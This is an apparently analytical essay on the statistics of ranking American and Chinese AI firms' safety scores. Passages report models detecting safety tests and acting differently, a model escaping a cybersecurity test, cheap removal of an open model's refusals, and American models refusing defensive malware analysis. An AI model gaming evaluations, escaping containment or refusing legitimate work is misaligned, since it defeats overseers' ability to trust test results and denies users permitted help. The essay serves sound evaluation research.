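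Much of this comes from missing firms rather than the weights themselves. A firm with no usage figure gets a weight of zero, which removes xAI and Meta from the American side and Z.ai from the Chinese side. Without Z.ai, the Chinese AIR-Bench mean is only 0.82 even under equal weights. If Z.ai had more than 28 percent of Chinese use, and Qwen and DeepSeek split the rest in proportion to their users, the Chinese mean would again exceed the user-weighted American mean.

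The Olley-Pakes decomposition splits a usage-weighted mean into the unweighted mean and a usage term. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have an unweighted FLI mean of 2.32, and weighting by OpenRouter requests lowers it to 2.16, a usage term of −0.16. For Qwen and DeepSeek, the unweighted mean is 0.67 and the usage term is −0.13. Within each country's group of firms, developers on OpenRouter tend to send more requests to those with lower grades. The American mean still rises above 1.78 because the two lowest-scoring American firms have dropped out.

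The biggest gap in the Chinese data is ByteDance, which FLI doesn't grade even though its Doubao app has 60 percent of the combined user count of the three leading apps. With user weights, ByteDance would need an FLI score of about 3.14, well above Anthropic's 2.66, for the Chinese mean to reach the American 2.16.

### How extreme the weights would have to be

When usage data are this patchy, break-even weights are more informative than any single weighted mean. On FLI's scores, xAI is the only American firm below the Chinese mean of 0.74, so only heavy use of xAI could reverse the order. The other four American firms average 2.07. If they shared the remaining use equally and xAI had weight w, the countries would tie when

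0.65w + 2.07(1 − w) = 0.74, so w = 1.33 ÷ 1.42 = 0.94

The assumption that the other firms share use equally favours the United States slightly. The weights most favourable to China would assign all Chinese use to its best firm, Z.ai (0.88), and all American use outside xAI to Meta (1.32). Even with those weights, China comes out ahead only if xAI (0.65) has more than (1.32 − 0.88) ÷ (1.32 − 0.65) = 66 percent of American use.

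The known user counts make such a share impossible on that measure. Take OpenAI's 1.2 billion users and Google's 1 billion, and suppose xAI had N billion. For the American mean to fall to Z.ai's 0.88,

(1.2 × 2.28 + 1.0 × 2.01 + 0.65N) ÷ (2.2 + N) = 0.88

which gives N = 12.2. That is more people than there are on Earth, and including Anthropic's and Meta's users would raise the number further.

Other weights lead to the same conclusion. In the Menlo Ventures survey, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69 percent of American companies' AI spending. If all the remaining spending had gone to xAI, the American mean would still be at least 0.69 × 2.01 + 0.31 × 0.65 = 1.59. If firms were weighted by downloads, the American mean would depend heavily on Meta's score, but that score, 1.32, is higher than any Chinese firm's.

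AIR-Bench needs much less extreme weights. In November 2025 the American models led by 0.129 under equal weights. Qwen had 0.79, and Z.ai and DeepSeek averaged 0.515. China would have matched the unweighted American mean of 0.736 if

0.79q + 0.515(1 − q) = 0.736, so q = 0.80

Qwen's share of app users, app uses and American spending is well below 80 percent, though its share of downloads might be closer. Among the American firms, xAI would have needed a 51 percent share, compared with 94 percent under FLI's scores.

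China's lead was even smaller in May 2026. OpenAI scored 0.93 and the other three American models averaged 0.80, so weighting by use would put the United States above the unweighted Chinese mean if OpenAI accounted for more than 46 percent of the use of American models. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, so a share that large is plausible.

The American lead on FLI's overall scores is therefore robust to usage weights, but neither country's lead on AIR-Bench has been, at least since May. A usage-weighted FLI mean is the average grade of the companies that people use, not the rate at which their models do damage. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in production.

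### When one country's models do riskier work

Even a real rate of harm can mislead if the two countries' models do different work. In an invented example, people use each country's models 1,000 times, for everyday questions and for computer security:

| Use | Country A: uses | Failures | Rate | Country B: uses | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 500 | 5 | 1% | 900 | 18 | 2% |
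| Computer security | 500 | 50 | 10% | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| All uses | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |

Country A's models are safer than Country B's for both everyday questions and security work, yet they fail almost twice as often overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. It happens here because security work is riskier for both countries' models and A's models do five times as much of it. A's overall failure rate is 1 + 9r percent, where r is the share of its use that goes to security. B's overall rate is 3 percent, so A looks worse whenever r is above 2 ÷ 9, or about 22 percent.

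An analyst can remove the effect by applying the same mix of uses to both countries. With 30 percent security work, A's rate would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 percent and B's would be 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5.0 percent. A has the lower rate under any common mix because its rate is lower in both rows. If A were safer in only one row, the result would depend on the mix chosen.

Real models differ in what people use them for. Tunguz (2025), an investor writing about OpenRouter's data, reported that programming made up 60 percent of the use of Anthropic's models on the platform in November 2025 and 45 percent of the use of xAI's. In ChinaTechNews' July figures, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, had 21.3 percent of the tokens for security audits, and the American model Claude Opus 4.8 had 10.8 percent. Security audits are mostly defensive, but they are a sensitive use because they involve the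 same skills and much of the same code as attacks.

Safeguards can themselves cause such differences in how models are used. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) describes how Hugging Face investigated an intrusion by an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face first tried commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The refusals therefore shifted some high-risk work from American models to a Chinese one.

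This makes it hard to say whether an analyst should adjust for the mix. Blaming Chinese developers for a riskier mix would be unfair if defenders come to them because American models refuse too much. But attackers may also choose a model because its safeguards are weak, in which case the riskier mix is partly the developer's doing, and giving both countries the same mix would erase a real difference between them. The adjusted rate is better for choosing a model for a particular job, while the overall rate, reported alongside the mix, is right for estimating how much harm a country's models are involved in.

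Usage data rarely allow either calculation, since neither user counts nor token totals come with failure rates for each kind of work.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models make every usage-weighted comparison less reliable. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that people can run these models on any sufficiently powerful computer, so no central source has complete data on their use. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so usage data probably undercount Chinese models more than American ones. The effect on the Chinese mean depends on which firms' models are undercounted. If the missing use is mostly Qwen, adding it would raise China's FLI score, because Qwen's maker scores nearly twice as high as DeepSeek. If it is mostly Kimi, the effect is unknown, because FLI doesn't grade Kimi's maker, Moonshot.

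Users can also change the safeguards. If a share m of a model's use involves modified versions, then

score in use = (1 − m) × original score + m × score of modified versions

Suppose a model scores 80 as released and 20 after someone has removed its refusals. If 10 percent of use involves versions without refusals, the usage-weighted score is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74. This six-point drop could understate the added harm, because someone who removes a model's refusals is more likely than other users to want what it refused. A few percent of use could account for most of the deliberate harm but barely change the average.

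Little is known about m. In Menlo Ventures' survey, 10 percent of AI developers used post-training (further training of a finished model) in 2026, up from 6 percent a year earlier. That isn't an estimate of m, because it counts developers instead of uses and doesn't measure whether the training weakened the safeguards. A company may well make a model safer for its own customers. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent is allowed to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment. The company that deploys the model often controls both.

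The last difficulty is deciding whether to count use toward the country where the model was developed or the country where it is used. These differ whenever an American company runs a Chinese model, as the coding company Cursor does.

Suppose people in the United States use American models 70 times and Chinese open-weight models 30 times, while people in China use only Chinese models, 100 times. American models score 80 and Chinese models score 50. American companies then add filters to the Chinese models they run, which raises those models' score from 50 to 75.

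| Definition | US | China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| By developer, before the filters | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| By place of use, before the filters | 71 | 50 | 21 |
| By developer, after the filters | 80 | 55.8 | 24.2 |
| By place of use, after the filters | 78.5 | 50 | 28.5 |

The filters change which method gives the larger American lead, from counting by developer to counting by place of use. Counting by developer also credits China with safety work that American companies did, giving it a score of (30 × 75 + 100 × 50) ÷ 130 = 55.8.

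The Menlo Ventures figures allow a rough estimate of how much counting by place of use would change the American FLI mean, based on use by American businesses. Open models' share rose to 19 percent in 2026. If that is a share of tokens, which fits the survey's prices and volumes, and 89 percent of those tokens went to Chinese models, then about 17 percent of the tokens American companies use come from Chinese models. Weighting by tokens would then lower the American mean from 1.78 to 0.83 × 1.78 + 0.17 × 0.74 = 1.60, assuming Moonshot would score about as well as the Chinese firms FLI grades. Open models cost $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed ones, so they would make up only about 4 percent of spending. Weighting by spending would lower the American mean only to about 1.75.

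## Testing whether a national comparison survives other choices

Leave-one-out tests and break-even weights change one choice and hold the rest fixed, so they can miss a reversal that takes two changes at once. They can also mislead an analyst about how much a choice matters, because its effect can depend on the other choices. In the invented example at the start, dropping country A's best firm turned a 10-point lead over B into a 5-point deficit when each country was scored by the mean of its firms, but it would have changed nothing under the minimum. To test how robust a national comparison is, an analyst has to vary several choices together.

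### Varying the choices together

The OECD handbook, written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out a procedure for testing whether a comparison survives other choices. Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola, who helped write the handbook, had already described the approach in a 2005 paper on checking the quality of composite indices.

The analyst starts by listing every choice a reasonable person could have made differently. The handbook's list covers which indicators to include, errors in the data, missing values, normalisation, the weighting method, the weights themselves and the aggregation formula. The analyst then gives each option a probability, draws one combination of options at random, recomputes the index and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the index is. The handbook calls this procedure uncertainty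 analysis. Next, the analyst works out which choices cause the spread, which is sensitivity analysis in the strict sense.

Its usual tools are Sobol indices. Let Y be the result, such as one country's lead over another, and Xᵢ one of the choices. E stands for an average and V for a variance.

first-order index = V[E(Y | Xᵢ)] ÷ V(Y)

total index = E[V(Y | all choices except Xᵢ)] ÷ V(Y)

A choice's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if everyone agreed on that choice. Its total index is the share that would remain, on average, if everyone agreed on all the other choices. If a choice's total index is much larger than its first-order index, its effect depends on the other choices.

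The two invented countries make a small worked case. Suppose the mean and the minimum are equally likely, and so are keeping and dropping A's best firm. These are A's leads over B (the worked case and all calculations from AI scores in this section are own arithmetic):

| Rule | All of A's firms | Without A's best firm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Minimum | −15 | −15 | −15 |
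| Average | −2.5 | −10 | −6.25 |

The variance of the four leads is 104.7. The average leads under the two rules, 2.5 and −15, have a variance of 76.6, so the rule's first-order index is 76.6 ÷ 104.7 = 0.73. The average leads with the firm kept and dropped, −2.5 and −10, have a variance of 14.1, so the index for that choice is 0.13.

These two indices add up to 0.87. The remaining 0.13 is an interaction, because dropping the firm matters under the mean but not under the minimum. The total indices, which include the interaction, are 0.87 for the rule and 0.27 for the firm. An analyst with time to argue about only one of the two choices should therefore argue about the rule.

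### An index that failed the test

The OECD handbook applies the method to the Technology Achievement Index, a 2001 ranking of countries on eight indicators such as patents, internet use and schooling. It varies five choices: three ways of normalising the data, which indicator to drop (one of the eight or none), three aggregation formulas, three weighting methods, and which of 20 experts supplies the weights. That would make 3 × 9 × 3 × 3 × 20 = 4,860 combinations, but some of the methods don't work together.

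For each combination they calculated how far the 23 countries had moved, on average, from their original ranks. The average shift was almost three places, and with one formula it could reach nine. Korea, for example, came fifth under a linear formula and sixteenth under a geometric mean, both with equal weights. The authors concluded that if these choices reflect real disagreement among experts, the index isn't a robust measure of technological achievement. These are the Sobol indices for the average shift:

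| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation formula | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Dropping an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Which expert sets the weights | 0.068 | 0.402 |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Normalisation | 0.000 | 0.008 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.499, so about half of the variance came from interactions. The choice of weighting method explained under 4 percent of the variance on its own, but about a third when its interactions with other choices are included. Someone who had tested only the weighting methods might have stopped worrying about them.

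Normalisation hardly mattered here, although it had a large effect on the American lead on HELM Safety. One reason is that the handbook measured changes in rank, and min-max scaling didn't change the ranking on HELM Safety either. An analyst therefore has to decide whether the claim is about which country leads or by how much, because the same choice can greatly change the size of a lead without changing the ranking.

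The index did much better once everyone was assumed to agree on a linear formula. Even without that assumption, countries near the top and bottom moved less than those in the middle. Some comparisons in an index may therefore still be useful after a poor result, which can also show which disagreement is worth settling first.

### Tests that need no sampling

Some comparisons can't be reversed by changing the weights. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that one country stays level with or ahead of another under every set of weights if and only if it is level or ahead on every indicator. A country that meets this condition can't have a lower weighted mean, but if it trails on even one indicator, putting all the weight there places it behind.

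This condition, called dominance, also holds under any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores, so it works for letter grades, whose point values are somewhat arbitrary. It would hold for the geometric mean and the minimum too, since neither can fall when a score rises. If one country dominates another, only a change in the indicators or the evidence can reverse their order, whatever the normalisation, weights or formula.

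Without dominance, the order depends on the weights, and the question becomes how far they would have to move. Foster and colleagues imagine an analyst who trusts the original weights to a degree of 1 − ε and lets a critic distribute the remaining ε. The largest ε at which no critic can reverse the order is

r = A ÷ (A + B)

where A is the leader's advantage under the original weights and B is its largest deficit on any single indicator. If there is no deficit, r is 100 percent.

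They illustrate this with the 2004 Human Development Index, an equally weighted mean of health, education and standard of living:

| Comparison | Overall lead | Health | Education | Standard of living | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia over Sweden | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 100% |
| Iceland over the United States | 0.012 | 0.056 | 0.010 | −0.031 | 27.9% |
| Ireland over Canada | 0.006 | −0.037 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 14.3% |

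Australia leads Sweden by the same overall margin as Ireland leads Canada. No choice of weights could put Sweden ahead of Australia, but Canada would overtake Ireland if the weight on health rose from 33 to about 43 percent. The size of a lead is therefore a poor guide to how secure it is. Across all 177 countries in the index, 69.7 percent of pairs were fully robust to the choice of weights, but among the top ten countries, only four of 45 pairs were.

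Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, object that a test against all possible weights includes absurd ones, such as giving one indicator all the weight, which defeats the purpose of combining several. They suggest agreeing on a minimum and maximum weight for each indicator, then checking the order only within those limits. Because the index is linear, checking the corners of the permitted region is enough. With three indicators and limits of 20 and 50 percent, the corners are the six ways of assigning weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent.

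Agreeing on limits for the weights may be as hard as agreeing on the weights themselves. *Uncertainty and robustness in composite indices rankings* (Permanyer, 2012) measures how quickly the possible rankings diverge as the permitted set of weights grows, which at least shows how much wider disagreement would affect the rankings.

Publishers of rankings have often skipped such checks. The OECD handbook noted in 2008 that very few studies considered the uncertainty in building an index. Foster and colleagues complained in 2012 that economists routinely publish diagnostic statistics with a regression, but composite indices appeared with nothing comparable.

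The same standard should apply to rankings of countries' AI, such as Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, the Global Index on Responsible AI and the Global Index for AI Safety. Stanford's tool usefully lets users change the weights, but a reader who changes one weight at a time could easily miss interactions like those that accounted for half the variance in the technology index. Readers need a published range of ranks for each country and the indicator scores needed to recalculate it.

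### Twenty-four comparisons from one set of grades

The July 2026 grades from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) are few enough to test without sampling. The next table compares the five American firms, counting Google DeepMind as American, with the three Chinese firms in each of FLI's six domains. It gives the American lead in points under four ways of summarising a country, with each letter grade converted to the lowest value in its band. "Best" and "worst" are a country's highest and lowest grades in that domain, so they may belong to different firms in different rows.

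| Domain | Mean | Median | Best firm | Worst firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.70 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.47 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.37 | 1.70 | 2.30 | 0 (tie) |
| Information sharing | 1.30 | 1.70 | 2.30 | 0.30 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0 (tie) |
| Current harms | 0.11 (undecided) | 0.30 | 1.00 | −0.70 |

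The United States leads in 21 of the 24 cells, China leads in one, and two are ties. China leads in the comparison of each country's worst firm on current harms, where xAI has an F and the lowest Chinese grade is DeepSeek's D-. Only 20 of the American leads are certain, because the letter grades are not precise enough to determine which country has the higher mean on current harms. Both ties are between firms with an F, and either firm could have the higher underlying score.

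The grid contains every combination of domain and summary, so its Sobol indices can be calculated without sampling. If all 24 cells are equally likely, the choice of summary accounts for 53 percent of the variance in the American lead, the choice of domain for 41 percent and their interaction for 6 percent. These shares depend on which options the analyst allows. If the only summaries allowed are the mean and the median, the domain accounts for 92 percent and the summary for 5 percent. For an analyst who won't describe a country by its best or worst firm, the choice of which parts of safety to count therefore matters much more than the choice of summary.

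Dominance gives a stronger result for individual firms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher grade than every Chinese firm in all six domains, so no set of domain weights could place Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek above any of the three. Meta's letter grade equals or exceeds DeepSeek's in every domain, though DeepSeek's exact score could be higher in the two domains where they tie. Neither firm dominates in the other five of the 15 pairs, which are Meta against Z.ai and Alibaba, and xAI against all three Chinese firms.

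The same test works for the columns of the grid. The United States leads in every domain when countries are compared by their median or best firm, so no domain weights can reverse either result. For the mean, in the case most favourable to China, A is 1.044 and B is 0.19. The formula from Foster and colleagues then gives an r of 85 percent, which corresponds to the break-even weight of 87 percent for current harms.

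The American lead is much weaker in the worst-firm column. It averages 0.22 at equal weights, and r is 0.22 ÷ (0.22 + 0.70) = 24 percent. China would move ahead if current harms had more than about 36 percent of the weight and the other domains shared the rest equally. Under the limits that Seth and McGillivray recommend, the American lead survives if every domain must have between 10 and 25 percent of the weight, but not if the range is 5 to 30 percent. If every possible set of weights were equally likely, the United States would be ahead in 86 percent of cases.

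That last percentage is less reassuring than it sounds. It treats the bottom of each letter grade's band as the exact score, but the real scores within the F band could erase the 0.22 lead even with the weights unchanged. It is also a share of random weightings, which may not be sensible ones.

### What the grid cannot test

The OECD handbook says robustness is "certainly not" enough to guarantee a sensible index. All 24 cells come from the same seven reviewers grading the same evidence on the same 37 indicators, so the 21 American leads are far from independent confirmations. A fifth column using a trimmed mean would add five or six American leads but no new information about the firms.

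The domains also overlap, as the correlations between them showed. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013) link the share of robust comparisons in an index to how closely its indicators are associated in *Composite Indices*. If indicators move together, a country that leads on one will usually lead on the others, and the weights will matter little. The American lead survives reweighting perhaps partly because several domains reward the same habits, such as publishing detailed documents.

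If those habits are a poor guide to safety, or if FLI's indicators favour American ones, reweighting the same grades won't correct the bias. The Chinese firms may also do safety work that the reviewers never saw. To close the gap in the overall scores without any change on current harms, that work would have to be worth 6 × 1.044 ÷ 5 = 1.25 points per firm in each of the other five domains, which is about the distance from a D to a C+. I find it hard to believe that all three firms are hiding that much good practice, but the grid doesn't rule it out.

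### Indices from other organisations

A better check is an index that someone else built from different evidence. The Center for AI Safety runs its six tests on the models itself, so its results depend much less on what companies disclose. Some of the tests cover jailbreaks, overconfidence, deception in text-based scenarios and harmful actions in text adventure games. In FLI's summary of the May 2026 results, the American models were also ahead on average.

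The two indices aren't fully independent, because the Center's tests are one of the nine indicators in FLI's current-harms domain. If reviewers weighted those nine equally, the tests would make up 1/54 of a firm's FLI score, far too little to explain the agreement. The Center's results therefore provide useful support for the American lead, although one Chinese result is missing.

Treating American firms as alike also hides differences in their models' risk scores. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best risk score, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model on both capability leaderboards, came ninth.

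EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) uses different criteria again, scoring 17 models on respect for human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of socially harmful actions. EuroSafeAI labels the data preliminary. It describes the four criteria as equally weighted, but each published total matches the average of only three component scores.

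Thirteen of the models are American and four are from DeepSeek, so the Chinese side is a single firm:

| Summary | United States | DeepSeek | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all models | 72.1 | 69.8 | 2.3 |
| Median model | 73 | 70.5 | 2.5 |
| Best model | 81 | 73 | 8 |
| Worst model | 60 | 65 | −5 |

The pattern resembles FLI's grades on current harms. The United States is narrowly ahead on the mean and clearly ahead when only the best models are compared, but xAI has the lowest score. Comparing only Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 with DeepSeek V4 Pro would double the American lead to 4.8 points, because the full American list includes several smaller or faster models.

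The American models have the higher average on only two of the three component scores, though. DeepSeek leads on the third by 2.3 points, and it would move ahead overall if that component had more than about two thirds of the weight and the other two shared the rest equally.

EuroSafeAI and FLI agree more closely on the order of the firms than on the size of the national gap. Averaging each firm's models in EuroSafeAI's data gives Anthropic 80, OpenAI 74, Google 71, DeepSeek 70 and xAI 66. FLI ranks these five in the same order except that DeepSeek and xAI swap places, so the two groups disagree on whether the weakest firm is American or Chinese. They have the same top three despite using different criteria and methods, which is decent evidence that those firms' high marks aren't an accident of FLI's indicators.

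EuroSafeAI can't confirm FLI's claims about catastrophic risk, because a model's answers about democracy or history are weak evidence of whether its developer could contain it. Agreement between independent indices is most informative when they measure the same thing in different ways, and these two indices only partly overlap in what they measure.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a separately built index can be wrong if models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Chow (June 2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Neo Research, a safety evaluation lab in Singapore, gave Chinese models a test developed by Anthropic. The test uses fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

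Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising the test to recognising it nearly as often as American models. Rates still varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus recognised the test nearly 80 percent of the time. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports 60 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39 percent for Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and 17 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

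If a is the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, then

measured score = a × score when it recognises the test + (1 − a) × score when it doesn't

Suppose two models both have a measured safety score of 90, and both behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If the first recognises 80 percent of runs, its score on the remaining runs is (90 − 80) ÷ 0.2 = 50. If the second recognises 17 percent, its score on the remaining runs is (90 − 17) ÷ 0.83 = 88. The two models would behave very differently in ordinary use despite their equal scores. An American model could therefore lead slightly on such a test even if a Chinese model were much safer in ordinary use.

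That is close to the worst case, since a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Recognition probably matters less for plain harmful requests like those in AIR-Bench, which look much the same whether they come from a tester or a criminal. It is a bigger concern for elaborate fictional scenarios, including the adventure games in the Center for AI Safety's index. It can also distort trends, so if Chinese models get better at spotting tests and score higher on such scenarios, an analyst can't assume they have become safer.

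An index that scores missing results as zero would penalise a developer for withholding results it thought were misleading. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it withheld the full results of one set of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The scenarios were meant to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes, but it often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic no longer trusted the results to represent the model's real behaviour.

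A single correction for each country would not solve this, because the order changes with the test. In a separate analysis, LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 referred to the evaluation setup in about 61 percent of its runs, compared with 28 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Kimi K3 sometimes mentioned a grader that didn't exist.

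## Choosing an aggregation rule for a policy claim

When the United States leads under one aggregation rule and China under another, which rule to use depends on what the claim is for and, if the claim concerns harm, on how the harm comes about. Robustness tests can't determine which rule to use.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways to combine separate efforts into something a whole community shares: taking their sum, the smallest of them (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same distinction to computer security and illustrated it with a city's defences. If the strength of a wall depends on the builders' combined work, the city's safety depends on the sum of their efforts. If attackers can climb over the wall at its lowest point, safety depends on the weakest link. If there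 are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best shot.

AI safety has elements of all three. Everyday mistakes add up across users, while an attacker who needs only one compliant model will look for the lowest part of the wall. Safety research can be a best shot, because once one laboratory publishes a method that works, others can copy it. The choice of rule therefore follows from the question:

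| Policy question | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| How much everyday harm do users suffer? | Mean weighted by use and severity |
| Could someone use one of the country's models in a catastrophic attack? | Weakest safeguards among capable models |
| How responsibly do the country's developers behave? | Unweighted mean of firms |
| Has a law made developers safer? | Change in the share of firms above a fixed bar |
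| Which model should an agency buy? | Each model's own results, with no national score |

### Everyday harm

For ordinary failures, such as bad medical advice or a leaked address, the expected harm from a country's models is

expected harm = Σ uses × failure rate × average severity

where the sum runs over the models. Dividing by the total number of uses gives the harm per use:

harm per use = Σ share of use × failure rate × average severity

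If failures are equally severe everywhere, this is a usage-weighted mean of the failure rates, multiplied by a constant.

Suppose country A has one chatbot with 900 million uses and a failure rate of 0.1 percent, and another with 100 million uses and a failure rate of 1 percent. Together they fail 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 million times, or in 0.19 percent of uses. An unweighted mean of the two rates would be 0.55 percent, almost three times the actual rate. Country B has a single chatbot that fails in 1 percent of 100 million uses, or 1 million times. A's chatbots therefore cause nearly twice as many failures as B's, although B's is about five times as likely to fail per use. People who call a country's AI "safer" usually mean that it has a lower failure rate, but a regulator deciding how many investigators to hire needs the total number of failures.

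Usage weights understate the danger of a model with few users if the analyst leaves out severity. If failures of A's smaller chatbot are ten times as harmful, perhaps because people use it for medical questions, it causes 10 ÷ 10.9 = 92 percent of the harm with 10 percent of the use. Usage weights are harder to defend when harm isn't proportional to use. A model that helps one person build a biological weapon could do more damage than all the everyday failures combined, yet that person's few conversations would barely affect its usage share.

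### Catastrophic misuse

For that kind of harm, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one model gives an attacker what they need. If pᵢ is the chance that the attacker succeeds with model i, and the models fail independently, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

In an invented example, country A has five equally capable models. Four of them fail with a probability of 1 percent and the fifth with a probability of 30 percent. Country B has three models that each fail with a probability of 10 percent.

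| Measure | Country A | Country B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failure probability | 6.8% | 10% | A |
| At least one failure, if models fail independently | 33% | 27% | B |
| At least one failure, if an attack that beats a stronger model also beats every weaker one | 30% | 10% | B |

The last row is equivalent to the weakest-link rule, since only the worst model in each country counts. Real models fall between full independence and full overlap, because some jailbreaks work on many models and others on only one. The probability cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, which is 34 percent for A and 30 percent for B. So A is at least as risky as B in this example, however the failures are related, even though A has the better average.

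The formula also shows that safety work would do the most good at A's fifth developer. Cutting that developer's failure probability from 30 to 20 percent would lower A's risk from 33 to 23 percent. Eliminating all remaining failures at the four careful developers would lower it only to 30 percent.

The weakest-link rule has to be limited to capable models, since a model that can't help an attacker doesn't add to the risk. Among capable models, those with open weights need separate treatment. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives figures from the House chairmen's November report for the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai). The model originally refused about 95 percent of requests, but someone could reduce that to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. An open-weight model's original refusal rate is therefore almost irrelevant against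 an attacker with a few thousand dollars, and the weakest-link question becomes which country has released the most capable open weights.

The answer can change with a single release. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If so, closed Chinese models would have to be judged by their safeguards, as closed American ones are, and a stronger open model from another country could become the weakest link.

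This rule lets one firm determine a country's score. That is appropriate for a claim about danger, because attackers choose the model, but it would be unfair for a claim about how the country's developers behave. The number of firms also matters. Varian shows that when contributors have different costs, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable. FLI graded five American firms and three Chinese ones, so the American side had more chances to include a very low score. In July 2026 the weakest American firm scored 0.65 and the weakest Chinese firm 0.47, a lead of 0.18. If an analyst drew three of the five American firms at random, their lowest score would average 0.99, and the lead would be 0.52 (own arithmetic). The 0.52 lead is the fairer comparison of conduct, but the 0.18 lead is right for misuse, since an attacker can choose from all five American firms.

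A middle course is to rank contributions from smallest to largest and give each rank its own weight, as Hirshleifer (1985) describes in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the original paper. In the opening example, country A's firms score 90, 60 and 30, and country B's score 55, 50 and 45. If the lowest firm has weight w and the other two split the remaining weight equally, A scores 75 − 45w and B scores 52.5 − 7.5w, so they tie at w = 0.6. One way to interpret w is as the share of attackers who find the weakest model, in which case B is safer if more than 60 percent of them do.

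A more fundamental problem is that attackers can use models from any country. In the example comparing five models with three, if attacks overlap fully, the risk to the world is 30 percent with or without B's models. If the models fail independently, the risk is 51 percent, and removing B's models would lower it to 33 percent. For catastrophic misuse, the useful national figure is how much a country's models add to the risk everyone already faces. Comparing two national scores doesn't provide that figure.

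In Varian's model, reliability in the weakest-link case depends on whoever gains least from it relative to the cost of their effort. Making people pay for failures isn't generally enough to bring everyone up to the best level of effort, but a standard of due care, with liability for anyone who falls short of it, is. This supports a minimum standard for every developer of a capable model, including those in countries with good averages.

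### Conduct and regulation

A claim about how a country's developers behave should usually give each firm equal weight, because each firm decides whether to test a model, publish the results or delay a release. Weighting by usage would make the claim mainly about the country's market leader.

Equal weights count a tiny start-up as much as Google. If FLI added five small American firms that each scored 0.5, the American mean would fall from 1.78 to (8.92 + 2.5) ÷ 10 = 1.14, though no existing firm's score had changed. An equal-weight comparison therefore needs the same rule for including firms in both countries.

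Most safety laws set a minimum, so the share of firms above a fixed bar is closer than the mean to what they are meant to change. The mean can rise even if only the best firm, already above the minimum, improves. A high share isn't evidence that a law worked, though, since firms may have met the bar before the law existed. A better estimate of the law's effect subtracts the change in the share in a country without the law from the change in a country with it.

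FLI's grades show how badly this can go with few firms. Among the firms that FLI graded in both July 2025 and July 2026, the share of Chinese firms with at least a D- rose from none of two to one of two, while the American share fell from five of five to four of five. The difference between the changes is 50 − (−20) = 70 percentage points in China's favour (own arithmetic). The whole result comes from two firms crossing the 0.7 threshold for a D-, as Z.ai rose from 0.62 to 0.88 and xAI fell to 0.65. The panel and some of the indicators had also changed. Someone could still present the result as a success for Chinese regulation, particularly since FLI attributed much of Z.ai's rating to that regulation.

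A fixed bar also encourages firms to meet it on paper without making their AI safer. *Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) describes how a president ordered a minister to improve the country's low position in a World Bank ranking of business regulation. The minister picked the key indicators and raised the ranking markedly with a few simple legal changes, then admitted they were unlikely to have any significant effect on development. A safety bar should therefore include something outsiders can test, such as resistance to a new set of jailbreaks.

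### Buying a model

An agency choosing a model can test the candidates on its own tasks, in the configuration it plans to use, instead of relying on a national score. A country's average adds little to those results, and models from the same country often differ more than the countries' averages do.

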